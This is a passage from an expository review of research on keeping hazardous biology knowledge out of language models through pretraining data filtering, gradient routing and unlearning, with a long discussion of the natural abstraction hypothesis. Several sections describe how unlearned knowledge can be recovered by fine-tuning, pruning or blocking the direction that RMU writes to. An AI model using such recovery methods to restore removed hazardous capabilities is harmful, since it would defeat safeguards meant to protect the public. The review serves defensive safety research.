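# Pretraining Data Filtering and Gradient Routing as Ways to Impose Knowledge Boundaries

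## Training, unlearning and the idea of a knowledge boundary

Pretraining data filtering and gradient routing are methods for building a language model that lacks a chosen body of knowledge. Both act during pretraining, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. The main alternative is post-hoc unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model.

Developers usually impose knowledge boundaries to prevent misuse. A model that can help a biology student can also, in principle, help someone make a virus more transmissible, and developers would like to remove the second ability without losing the first. This is hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because their safeguards have to survive further training by strangers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

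A knowledge boundary is the line between what a model should know and what it should not. People draw it using their own categories, such as "medicine", "biology" or "Spanish". Nothing in a neural network's design makes it organize knowledge by these categories, so it is an open question how well its knowledge can be divided along them.

### How a model learns from documents

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6.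 The average loss over many tokens measures how badly the model predicts text.

For each parameter, the program then works out how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the current batch of text, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The rule does not sort documents by subject, so a page about malaria can change any parameter, including those that a page about French history has just changed.

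Pretraining is the first and by far the largest run of such steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the typical fine-tuning learning rate is 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average, so each step changes the network much less.

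Researchers also use loss to gauge knowledge. If a model predicts unseen medical articles poorly but still predicts other text well, it presumably knows little medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, rely on this measure for most of their models. They caution that some removal methods intervene directly on the loss for forbidden tokens, which makes those methods look more effective than they are, so they also gave their largest models medical exam questions. Small models score close to chance on such exams whatever they know. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the text of the correct answer, which can show differences between models that right-or-wrong scoring misses.

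### Forget and retain domains, and their stand-ins

The forget domain is the knowledge that developers want to keep out of a model, and the retain domain is the knowledge they want to preserve. In practice, each is a set of labelled texts. The two domains can be close. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a model should explain how to culture yeast but not how to synthesise anthrax.

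Almost none of the research uses truly hazardous material as its forget domain, partly because a public collection of the most sensitive facts would help attackers. Testing a pretraining method also means training many models from scratch, and the models that researchers can afford are too small to have dangerous abilities worth removing. So researchers choose a harmless subject and treat it as if it were forbidden.

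| Forget domain | What the model should keep | Model size (parameters) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | General text, with biology as the nearest neighbour | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Rathi and Radford; also Glarou and Jaggi, up to 1.03 billion |
| Spanish | English, in a bilingual set of simple stories | 8 to 64 million | Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering* |
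| Biology articles in English Wikipedia | All other articles, with medicine, chemistry and the environment nearest | 254 million | Shilov and colleagues |
| Biology related to bioweapons, as tested by WMDP-Bio | General knowledge and ordinary school and college biology | 6.9 billion | O'Brien and colleagues |

Some of these stand-ins are harder to isolate than others. Spanish is easy to tell from English because many of its tokens never occur in English. Medicine overlaps with biology, and a model needs much of the same knowledge for both. This makes medicine a useful test case, because dangerous virology overlaps with ordinary virology in much the same way.

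WMDP-Bio comes closest to the real concern. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Li and colleagues published for testing unlearning. Its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or a single component of it. A typical question is about the attributes a bioterrorist agent must have to be effective. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and later used them to check the benchmark. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

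O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. Even with these changes, the benchmark measures factual recall, and making a weapon would take much more than that.

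### Two ways to unlearn

Post-hoc unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, with a loss designed to degrade a model's performance in one domain and preserve it in the rest. Two methods appear throughout the literature as the standard baselines.

Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alongside their benchmark. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next as it processes a token. At the outset the method picks a random direction u and keeps it fixed. On forget-domain text the loss is the squared distance

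‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

averaged over tokens, where h_new(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer and c is a constant that makes the target vector long. On retain-domain text the loss is ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖², the squared distance from the activation in the original model. Minimising a weighted sum of the two drags the activations for forbidden text toward one meaningless point and pins the others in place. The later layers can do little with what reaches them, and the model produces gibberish when the forbidden subject comes up.

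RMU works when judged by the model's answers. It lowered Zephyr's score on WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But it also damaged some knowledge outside the hazardous domain. Scores in introductory virology fell steeply, though those in college biology held up. Li and colleagues had used general encyclopedia text as the retain data because retain text close to the forget domain tended to reteach the hazardous material, so nothing in training distinguished hazardous biology from introductory virology.

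Circuit breaking comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed it to interrupt a model in the middle of a harmful answer. It also alters activations, but it has no fixed destination for them. Its loss on harmful text is

ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so pushing the activations past a right angle doesn't reduce this part of the loss further. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on benign text near their original values. Zou and colleagues also tried a random target, but found that it needed a lot of tuning and that orthogonality gave a better balance between robustness and preserved ability. O'Brien and colleagues used the method for unlearning, aiming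 to scramble whatever the activations encode about the forget domain.

### Why critics speak of a wrapper

Models that have undergone unlearning tend to regain the targeted knowledge quickly when someone fine-tunes them again, sometimes even on unrelated text. The leading explanation is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model.

The word "wrapper" comes from Jain and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning in models simple enough to analyse in detail. In one experiment they built a small transformer (the standard design for language models) that counted how often a certain letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using data in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model can get every answer right by running its old counter and adding a constant. If f is the original ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is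 the wrapper. Jain and colleagues found that such wrappers are often so localised that pruning a few weights or neurons restores the original behaviour. They saw a similar recovery in a model trained on simple stories. Circuit breaking comes close to adding a literal wrapper, since it trains only small added matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original weights frozen.

Counting letters is very different from biology, so evidence from larger models matters. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined two 3-billion-parameter models after they had unlearned facts about celebrities. It estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forbidden answer. Real erasure should weaken the neurons that raise this probability, but those neurons mostly kept their influence, and others had begun to lower it. RMU was one of the unlearning methods tested.

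In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks trained on logical formulas, where a researcher can read each clause of the formula directly off the weights. They used gradient ascent, which reverses training to raise the loss on the target, to unlearn one clause. This left the clause's pattern in the weights almost unchanged, as did subtracting the weight changes that had strengthened it. The pattern was gone only with distillation, in which a new network is trained to imitate the old one using only permitted data. At least at this tiny scale, a network never trained on the target seems to differ in kind from one that was trained on it and altered afterwards.

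The wrapper account is probably too simple for RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note, identified the direction of the junk that RMU injects into the activations and blocked the model from writing to it. This restored coherent answers and much of the lost knowledge, but not all of it. The note's tentative explanation is that RMU shifts neurons that used to carry the knowledge toward producing junk, so their old contribution is lost. Li and colleagues had themselves written that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They had in mind companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning as the last step before serving a model. It is harder to defend against an attacker who has the weights.

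### Acting earlier, and the question this raises

Data filtering removes documents or individual tokens in the forget domain from the corpus before pretraining. The model learns from what remains, so it should have little forbidden knowledge for a wrapper to cover.

Gradient routing keeps the forbidden text in the corpus but masks some gradients (sets them to zero) so that this text updates only a designated part of the network. After training, developers ablate that part by deleting or zeroing it, which should remove the knowledge.

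Both methods bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis, an older conjecture that a wide range of minds, including artificial ones, will converge on roughly the same concepts, and that these include most human concepts. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains the reasoning with a wheel. An exact description of a wheel would need more than 10^26 numbers to place its atoms, but a handful of numbers for its shape and rotation determine how it affects anything at a distance. Any mind that deals with wheels, whatever it is made of, therefore has reason to find that short summary. The site says that it is unknown whether the hypothesis is true, and that the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition. One candidate is the natural latent, roughly a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once its value is known. If the hypothesis holds for a category like "medicine",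 one might hope to find a natural division in a network's knowledge near where people draw the line.

Post-hoc unlearning may fail because models don't store different areas of knowledge in separable parts. Rathi and Radford come close to this view when they write that models "are not organized in a way that naturally lends itself" to surgical extraction. The wrapper account offers a different explanation. Fine-tuning stops once the loss is low, and hiding knowledge lowers the loss as surely as erasing it. Unlearning could therefore fail even in a network that stored all its medical knowledge in one place.

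Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a more direct test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia, using gradient routing for a different share of the training steps in each, which separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Instead of deleting anything, they then ran three standard unlearning methods on all six models. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinarily trained model under two of the methods. Under the third, the gap was small and within the noise. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training change may have altered more than the separation. Still, ordinary pretraining seems to leave biology entangled with other knowledge, and a different training procedure seems able to separate them somewhat.

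Success in imposing a knowledge boundary during pretraining could suggest that networks can be made to respect human categories, even if they do not do so unprompted. It is less clear whether it would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Training might strengthen a division that already existed close to the human one, or it might create a new one, and only an existing division would count as evidence for the hypothesis.

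## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts about removable knowledge

The natural abstraction hypothesis was not formulated with filtered training data in mind, so its predictions about removable knowledge have to be inferred. The hypothesis combines several claims, and the filtering and routing experiments bear on some of them much more than on others.

### The claims inside the hypothesis

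John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* and split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

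Wentworth's standard illustration is a gas in a box, which he uses again in *The Plan* (2025). Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time no observer, human or not, can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. The hypothesis extends this idea to trees, cars and most other things people have words for. According to the 2021 text, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts humans use. The Topos Institute slide deck *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* makes the weaker claim that most human concepts work this way, which a single unnatural human category would not refute.

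The evidence for the three claims is uneven. One early simulation supports abstractability. It used a randomly wired network of variables with linear relationships and Gaussian noise, and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. According to a summary in the discussion under Wentworth's 2021 post, between 3 and 10 numbers captured the information one region carried about the other. But people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the simulation couldn't test human-compatibility. For convergence, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that engineers have had some success merging separately trained neural networks. Both suggest a good deal of shared structure, but neither shows how far it extends.

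### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its data but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature behind the motion of molecules. Natural latents are an attempt to define mathematically which latent variables different minds should share. A latent L is natural over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given L:

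P(X₁, …, Xₙ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × … × P(Xₙ | L)

Someone who knows L learns nothing more about one part by looking at the others. Redundancy means that one can still infer L when any single part is missing. Together, these two conditions make L a summary of everything the parts have in common and nothing else.

Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post, allows an error ε, measured in bits:

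- Approximate mediation: D_KL( P(L, X₁, …, Xₙ) ‖ P(L) ∏ P(Xᵢ | L) ) ≤ ε
- Approximate redundancy: I(L ; Xᵢ | all the other parts) ≤ ε, for every i

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. I is mutual information, here the information about L that part i would add to the other parts. The 2025 paper uses a stricter form of redundancy, in which each part alone must nearly determine L. Formally, H(L | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H is the uncertainty about L that remains once Xᵢ is known. The stricter form simplifies the proofs and tightens the error bounds.

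The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice can read her latent off either part alone, that information is common to both parts, and Bob's latent must contain everything common to both. For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, which he can do because X₁ accounts for any link between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone, and by the same argument of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

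So natural latents are the concepts guaranteed to translate, but a trained network may not use them. Wentworth and Lorell think many systems will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still accounts for all the links between the parts, and a system with limited capacity benefits from using small summaries. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

Natural latents also don't always exist. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical companion post, gives the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one or two flips aren't enough to estimate it, and no other candidate for a natural latent does better.

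### A coin with missing flips

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, L, is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the parts are 100 flips of that coin. Mediation holds exactly, since the flips are independent once L is fixed. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because a missing flip would have added less than 0.0001 bits about L. The stricter form of redundancy fails for single flips, because one flip alone leaves 0.88 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about L. It holds if the parts are two blocks of 50 flips, since either block alone leaves about 0.006 bits.

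Suppose someone deletes flips at random and asks a second person to guess the bias from what remains. The best strategy is to guess the side that appears more often and toss a fair coin if there is a tie.

| Flips deleted | Flips left | Chance of guessing the bias correctly | Chance of guessing a given deleted flip correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99.998% | 70% |
| 50 | 50 | 99.8% | 70% |
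| 80 | 20 | 97% | 69% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 66% |
| 95 | 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

With half the flips deleted, the guesser gets the bias wrong about once in 600 attempts. Even with 95 deleted, the guess is right 84% of the time. But the result of any individual deleted flip is lost. The guesser can guess it correctly at most 70% of the time, even knowing the bias for certain.

*The Math* uses a die to illustrate an exception that also applies to the coin. Anyone who knows the exact number of heads and the other 99 flips can find the missing flip by subtraction. The exact total is therefore not a natural latent, although it looks very similar to the bias. A filtered corpus may likewise contain text that reveals a removed detail, such as a review article that reports the result of a deleted study.

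### Two predictions that pull apart

If we replace the coin flips with documents, the definitions seem to give two predictions about knowledge boundaries. These predictions are inferences from the definitions rather than claims by Wentworth or Lorell, and they are only as reliable as the analogy between a corpus and a set of coin flips.

*The Concepts* describes two ways in which a category such as "dog" can involve natural latents. First, many separate features of a single animal, such as its face, fur, bark or genome, would each be enough to identify it as a dog. Second, any large random sample of dogs gives about the same picture of what dogs are like, even though one dog may have three legs.

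If "medicine" is likewise a natural category of documents, then the title, the vocabulary and almost any paragraph should each be enough to identify a document as medical. A classifier should find such documents easily, different classifiers should mostly agree, and few documents should be borderline. Natural categories should therefore be easy to separate from the rest of the data.

Removing medical documents may not remove the general facts they teach. The fact that infections pass from person to person, for example, also leaves traces in novels, histories, insurance policies and news reports. If such a fact is a natural latent over the whole corpus, it should survive filtering, because the remaining documents still imply it, just as 50 flips still imply the coin's bias.

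If "medicine" is a natural category, a developer thus has reason to expect that medical documents will be easy to separate from the rest, but also that a model trained without them will still learn some medicine. Defenders of the hypothesis could cite a clean removal as proof of a natural boundary and a failed removal as proof of a natural latent, so that no result would count against it. Anyone testing it can avoid this by stating beforehand which latent they mean and what its parts are, because ease of separation depends on whether the features of one document agree about its subject, while survival of the knowledge depends on whether other documents also carry it. For example, a filter could find every medical document and the model could still learn from other text that infections cause fevers.

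The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that a filtered model should keep whatever many kinds of text imply and lose the details that appeared only in the deleted documents. That would suit developers fairly well, since the dangerous part of a subject often lies in the details. But a missing detail in biology can be more predictable than a coin flip, which is random even when the coin's bias is known. A missing step in a laboratory procedure has to obey chemistry, so a capable enough model might work it out from general principles.

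### Where the analogy fails

The table assumes random deletion, but a filter selects what to delete. Suppose a filter removes every head from 100 flips of a coin with bias 0.7. About 30 tails remain, and a guesser who doesn't know about the filter will conclude with near certainty that the bias is 0.3. A guesser who knows about the filter and the original number of flips can count the missing flips as heads and get the right answer. Redundancy preserves information when any single part is lost, but it may not when someone removes all the parts that share a feature, as data filtering is meant to do.

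What the hypothesis predicts also depends heavily on what the parts are. If they are only the medical documents, filtering removes all of them, and the last row of the table applies. The prediction that knowledge survives filtering applies only if the latent extends into the retain domain. Some medical knowledge clearly extends there through biology, and some probably doesn't.

The guesser in the example also makes perfect use of the remaining flips. A small language model uses its corpus far less well, and may fail to learn something the corpus implies. Ignorance in a model with 100 million parameters is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered text, and larger models are a better test.

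Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is of little help here because it requires the two agents to make the same predictions. A model trained without medicine predicts medical text worse than other models do, by design. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell have no such result for small differences between the agents' predictions, only partial workarounds, as one of them acknowledged in a discussion of the paper.

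Gradient routing needs medical knowledge to be separable inside the network, but the definitions describe only the data. A category can be obvious in the documents while the network stores its contents in the same weights as everything else. Wentworth writes in *The Plan* that natural latents reveal much about what information a system must pass around and much less about how the system should represent it. The prediction that this knowledge is easy to separate therefore applies fairly directly to filtering, but applying it to routing requires an extra assumption about how networks store what they learn.

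### Three properties that experiments could show

The experiments could show any of three properties, and people sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that developers can enforce a boundary by labeling the documents and training a model that lacks the forget domain but keeps the retain domain. Success with filtering shows that the labels covered most of the documents that carried the knowledge. In gradient routing, the labels determine which parameters each document can change, so the method might work about as well for an arbitrary category, which would be a useful control.

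The network also extends the boundary to cases nobody labelled. If developers label only some of the medical documents, the network can still learn from the unlabelled ones in the part designated for medicine. Researchers call this effect absorption. The labels can't fully explain it, because the network has to detect what the labelled and unlabelled documents have in common.

*The Concepts* argues that people must do nearly all the work of learning a word like "dog" before anyone points at a dog, by noticing patterns that other people also notice. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into those that contain a dog and those that don't, so a learner with no expectations would need an enormous number of labelled examples, yet people usually need only one to five. If a network correctly extends the label "medicine" from a few labelled documents, it had probably also picked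 up the relevant pattern before it saw the labels. That pattern could still be shallow, since a network can recognise Spanish from its vocabulary alone.

The strongest of the three properties is that the network forms the boundary on its own, under ordinary training without labels. This property is also the closest to the convergence claim. Wybitul and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining leaves biology entangled with other knowledge, which is some evidence that networks lack this property, at least for biology. But the result doesn't refute the convergence claim, because a network can have a concept of biology without storing its biological knowledge separately.

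Loss and exam scores can't show whether a network has this property. When a commenter on the 2021 post asked whether one could test convergence by comparing predictions and recommendations, Wentworth said no, because two systems can behave identically and have very different internal structures. *The Plan* proposes the more suitable test of training several kinds of network on real-world data and looking inside them for shared representations.

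### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which categories are natural. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a spider won't form the concept "Bulgaria" even if it is exposed to history lectures. The essay concludes that minds converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and aims, and that a hypothesis with so many conditions is close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

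Its clearest example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, in which a player can flip one pixel at a time. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A player with unlimited memory could store a separate instruction for every pixel, but a player that needs a short program will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another player has the same senses, memory limits and grid, but scores points for a white outer rim and a black central square, so it will divide the grid into a rim and a centre.

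In his reply beneath the essay, Wentworth accepts part of this. He agrees that minds have to share most of their environment to converge, but says similar senses matter less as ability grows, since people developed concepts of infrared and radio waves without being able to see either. He doesn't concede the point about aims and constraints. If capable, general-purpose systems with different aims failed to converge, he would count that as one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He thinks reasoning that doesn't go through natural abstractions will either be wrong or require enormous amounts of computation or data. Another commenter gave a good answer to the pixel game, which was that if both players were on one board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict what the other will do.

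The comments under the 2021 post discuss a harder case, in which people with the same kind of brain, sailing the same ocean, use different abstractions. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by following the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found Western maps just as baffling. Wentworth answers that a mind's aims and tools influence which abstractions it picks, but the environment fixes the set it can pick from, and this set is roughly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree concepts. He compares this to clustering algorithms, which may find two, three or six groups in the same data but won't find every arrangement in between.

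The claim that abstractions are discrete gives the hypothesis real content and defends it better than the appeal to capable, general-purpose systems does. Unless someone measures capability independently, a defender can excuse any failure to converge by saying that the system wasn't capable enough. Most filtering and routing experiments use small models, so this excuse will usually be available.

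Data matters more than aims for knowledge boundaries. Wentworth says that a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would probably never have a concept of snow, and he doesn't regard this as a problem for the hypothesis. Similarly, if a model trained on a corpus without medicine lacks medical concepts, that doesn't count against convergence, because its environment was different. The hypothesis suggests that such a model should pick up the broad concepts quickly once it has seen some medical text, though it could still know very few medical facts.

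Language models are also an odd test of convergence, because human categories are part of their environment. One commenter pointed out that a system trained to predict English captions will learn English categories whether or not they are natural in any deeper sense. Wentworth agreed with another commenter that an otherwise unnatural category can become natural if influential agents use it widely. Medicine has its own journals, university departments and library shelves, all of which leave traces in text. If a network separated medicine from other subjects on its own, that would show that the category is natural in human writing, but it would be much weaker evidence about minds that learn from the physical world without reading about it first.

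### Whether "hazardous biology" was ever a candidate

*The Concepts* suggests two quick checks on a candidate. The parts should be roughly independent given the candidate, and any typical subset of the parts should be enough to estimate it. "Spanish" does well on the second check, since almost any sentence reveals the language. "Medicine" does reasonably well, but less so where it overlaps with biology.

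"Hazardous biology" fits the definition of a natural abstraction poorly. If you remove the microbe's name from a protocol for growing a dangerous microbe, much of what remains could be a protocol for yeast, so the label may depend on a few words. The category also seems to fit the independence condition poorly, because texts on toxins and texts on viral transmission would still form separate groups within it. Whether a text is hazardous also depends on facts outside it. For example, a new vaccine can make an old paper less dangerous.

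Some commenters on Wentworth's posts doubt that concepts such as justice, love and humour are natural abstractions, because these seem to depend on human instincts or on how human minds are built. The concept "hazardous" similarly depends on human bodies, defences and intentions.

The best case for the category comes from how *The Concepts* treats laws. People invent laws and can change them, yet police officers, courts and citizens all act on the same ones. An alien who wanted to understand these people would need the concept of their laws, and couldn't change the laws by looking at the people differently. If scientists, journals and regulators agreed on a list of hazardous topics, the list would likewise be something real for a model to learn. But it would be a fact about what those people restrict, so a network could predict the list perfectly and still store the hazardous knowledge with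 the rest of microbiology.

The label may instead be a rough attempt to point at something more natural, such as pathogens or virology. Wentworth makes a similar point about property law. American landowners once controlled the space above their land without limit, and the law had to change after the aeroplane was invented. He thinks people already had the concept but wrote it down badly, and that definitions are only proxies for natural concepts. If the hazardous biology label is also such a proxy, and if natural categories are discrete, the effects of trying to remove hazardous biology should tend to spread to the nearest natural category. The damage that RMU did to introductory virology fits this prediction, but the choice of retain data explains it just as well, so it is weak evidence for discreteness.

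Developers still have good reasons to try to enforce a boundary around hazardous biology, but the natural abstraction hypothesis makes no clear prediction about whether they will succeed. Medicine, virology and Spanish are better test cases for the hypothesis, even though nobody needs to keep a model from learning Spanish.

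## Experiments that filter data before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous biology out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, although hazardous biology may not be a natural category. They used WMDP-Bio to define what counted as hazardous. Their method is crude and takes little compute, and it worked fairly well.

### Filtering documents with a word list and a classifier

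The first stage uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues built it from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP had labelled as close to bioweapons knowledge. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out the technical terms in each paper and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They also dropped terms that appeared too often in ordinary biology papers. A random sample of the final list contains "filoviruses" and "coronaviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A program approves any document that contains fewer than two of the listed terms. About 92% of the corpus passes at this stage, which takes almost no compute because searching for strings needs no neural network.

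A classifier can then review the rest. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text contains the unwanted knowledge. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers used a Llama model to rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

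Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. A second phase, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific and instructional text. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist in both phases and rejected every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treated the pretraining data the same way but sent flagged annealing documents to the classifier, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. The filtered models trained twice on part of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

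### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues report these scores before any attempt to tamper with the models. Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze (each answer scored separately) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
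| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Both filtered models score about at chance on the cloze version but 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice, and some of that gap is probably skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues found a hint of this when they mixed deliberately false biology into the annealing data. They hoped to push scores down further, but the scores often went up. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the answer options, even though it taught them nothing true.

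A low score could also mean that the filter had removed the model's practice with multiple-choice biology questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to them. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

The general tests show little damage. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is not good evidence that filtering helps, because that score also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice training, which suggests that it changes easily.

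The effect on harmless biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately and describe the effects on general abilities as minor, but their claim of no net degradation covers only subjects other than biology. They also left virology and medical genetics out of the harmless set because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for a safety study, but it means nobody measured the filter's effect on the subjects closest to the hazardous material, where one would expect the greatest loss of harmless knowledge.

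The unfiltered model also had fairly limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and it reached 53%. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model of similar size, scores 72%, so a filter for a commercial model would have more knowledge to keep out.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to prompting a large model with a written policy.

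Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions from MMLU, and a version of it without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. They then computed each classifier's F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged documents that belong to the category and recall (R) is the share of documents in the category that the classifier flags. F1 is high only if both are high. The prompted large model scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

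Chen and colleagues pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. With the small classifier and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

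They found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisy.

Filtering had a real but modest effect. It lowered the score by 2.9 points, leaving two thirds of the above-chance score, which was small to begin with. This drop is weak support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that they can effectively separate harmful from harmless data. They also reviewed samples of flagged documents by hand and found that these matched the intended category, which is evidence of good precision but doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

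Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the prompted one. It had the best F1 score, but filtering with it slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suggest this happened because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used for testing, and because harm is too nuanced to specify in a prompt. A classifier can therefore match people's labels very well on a test set, yet filtering with it may hardly affect what the model learns.

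### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford found that only 23% of the documents in their educational web corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and lets through many short medical passages. A model can learn something from such passages. For example, GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up basic French from the occasional French sentences in them.

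Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, and do so in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training never rewards it for predicting them. The loss on a text becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

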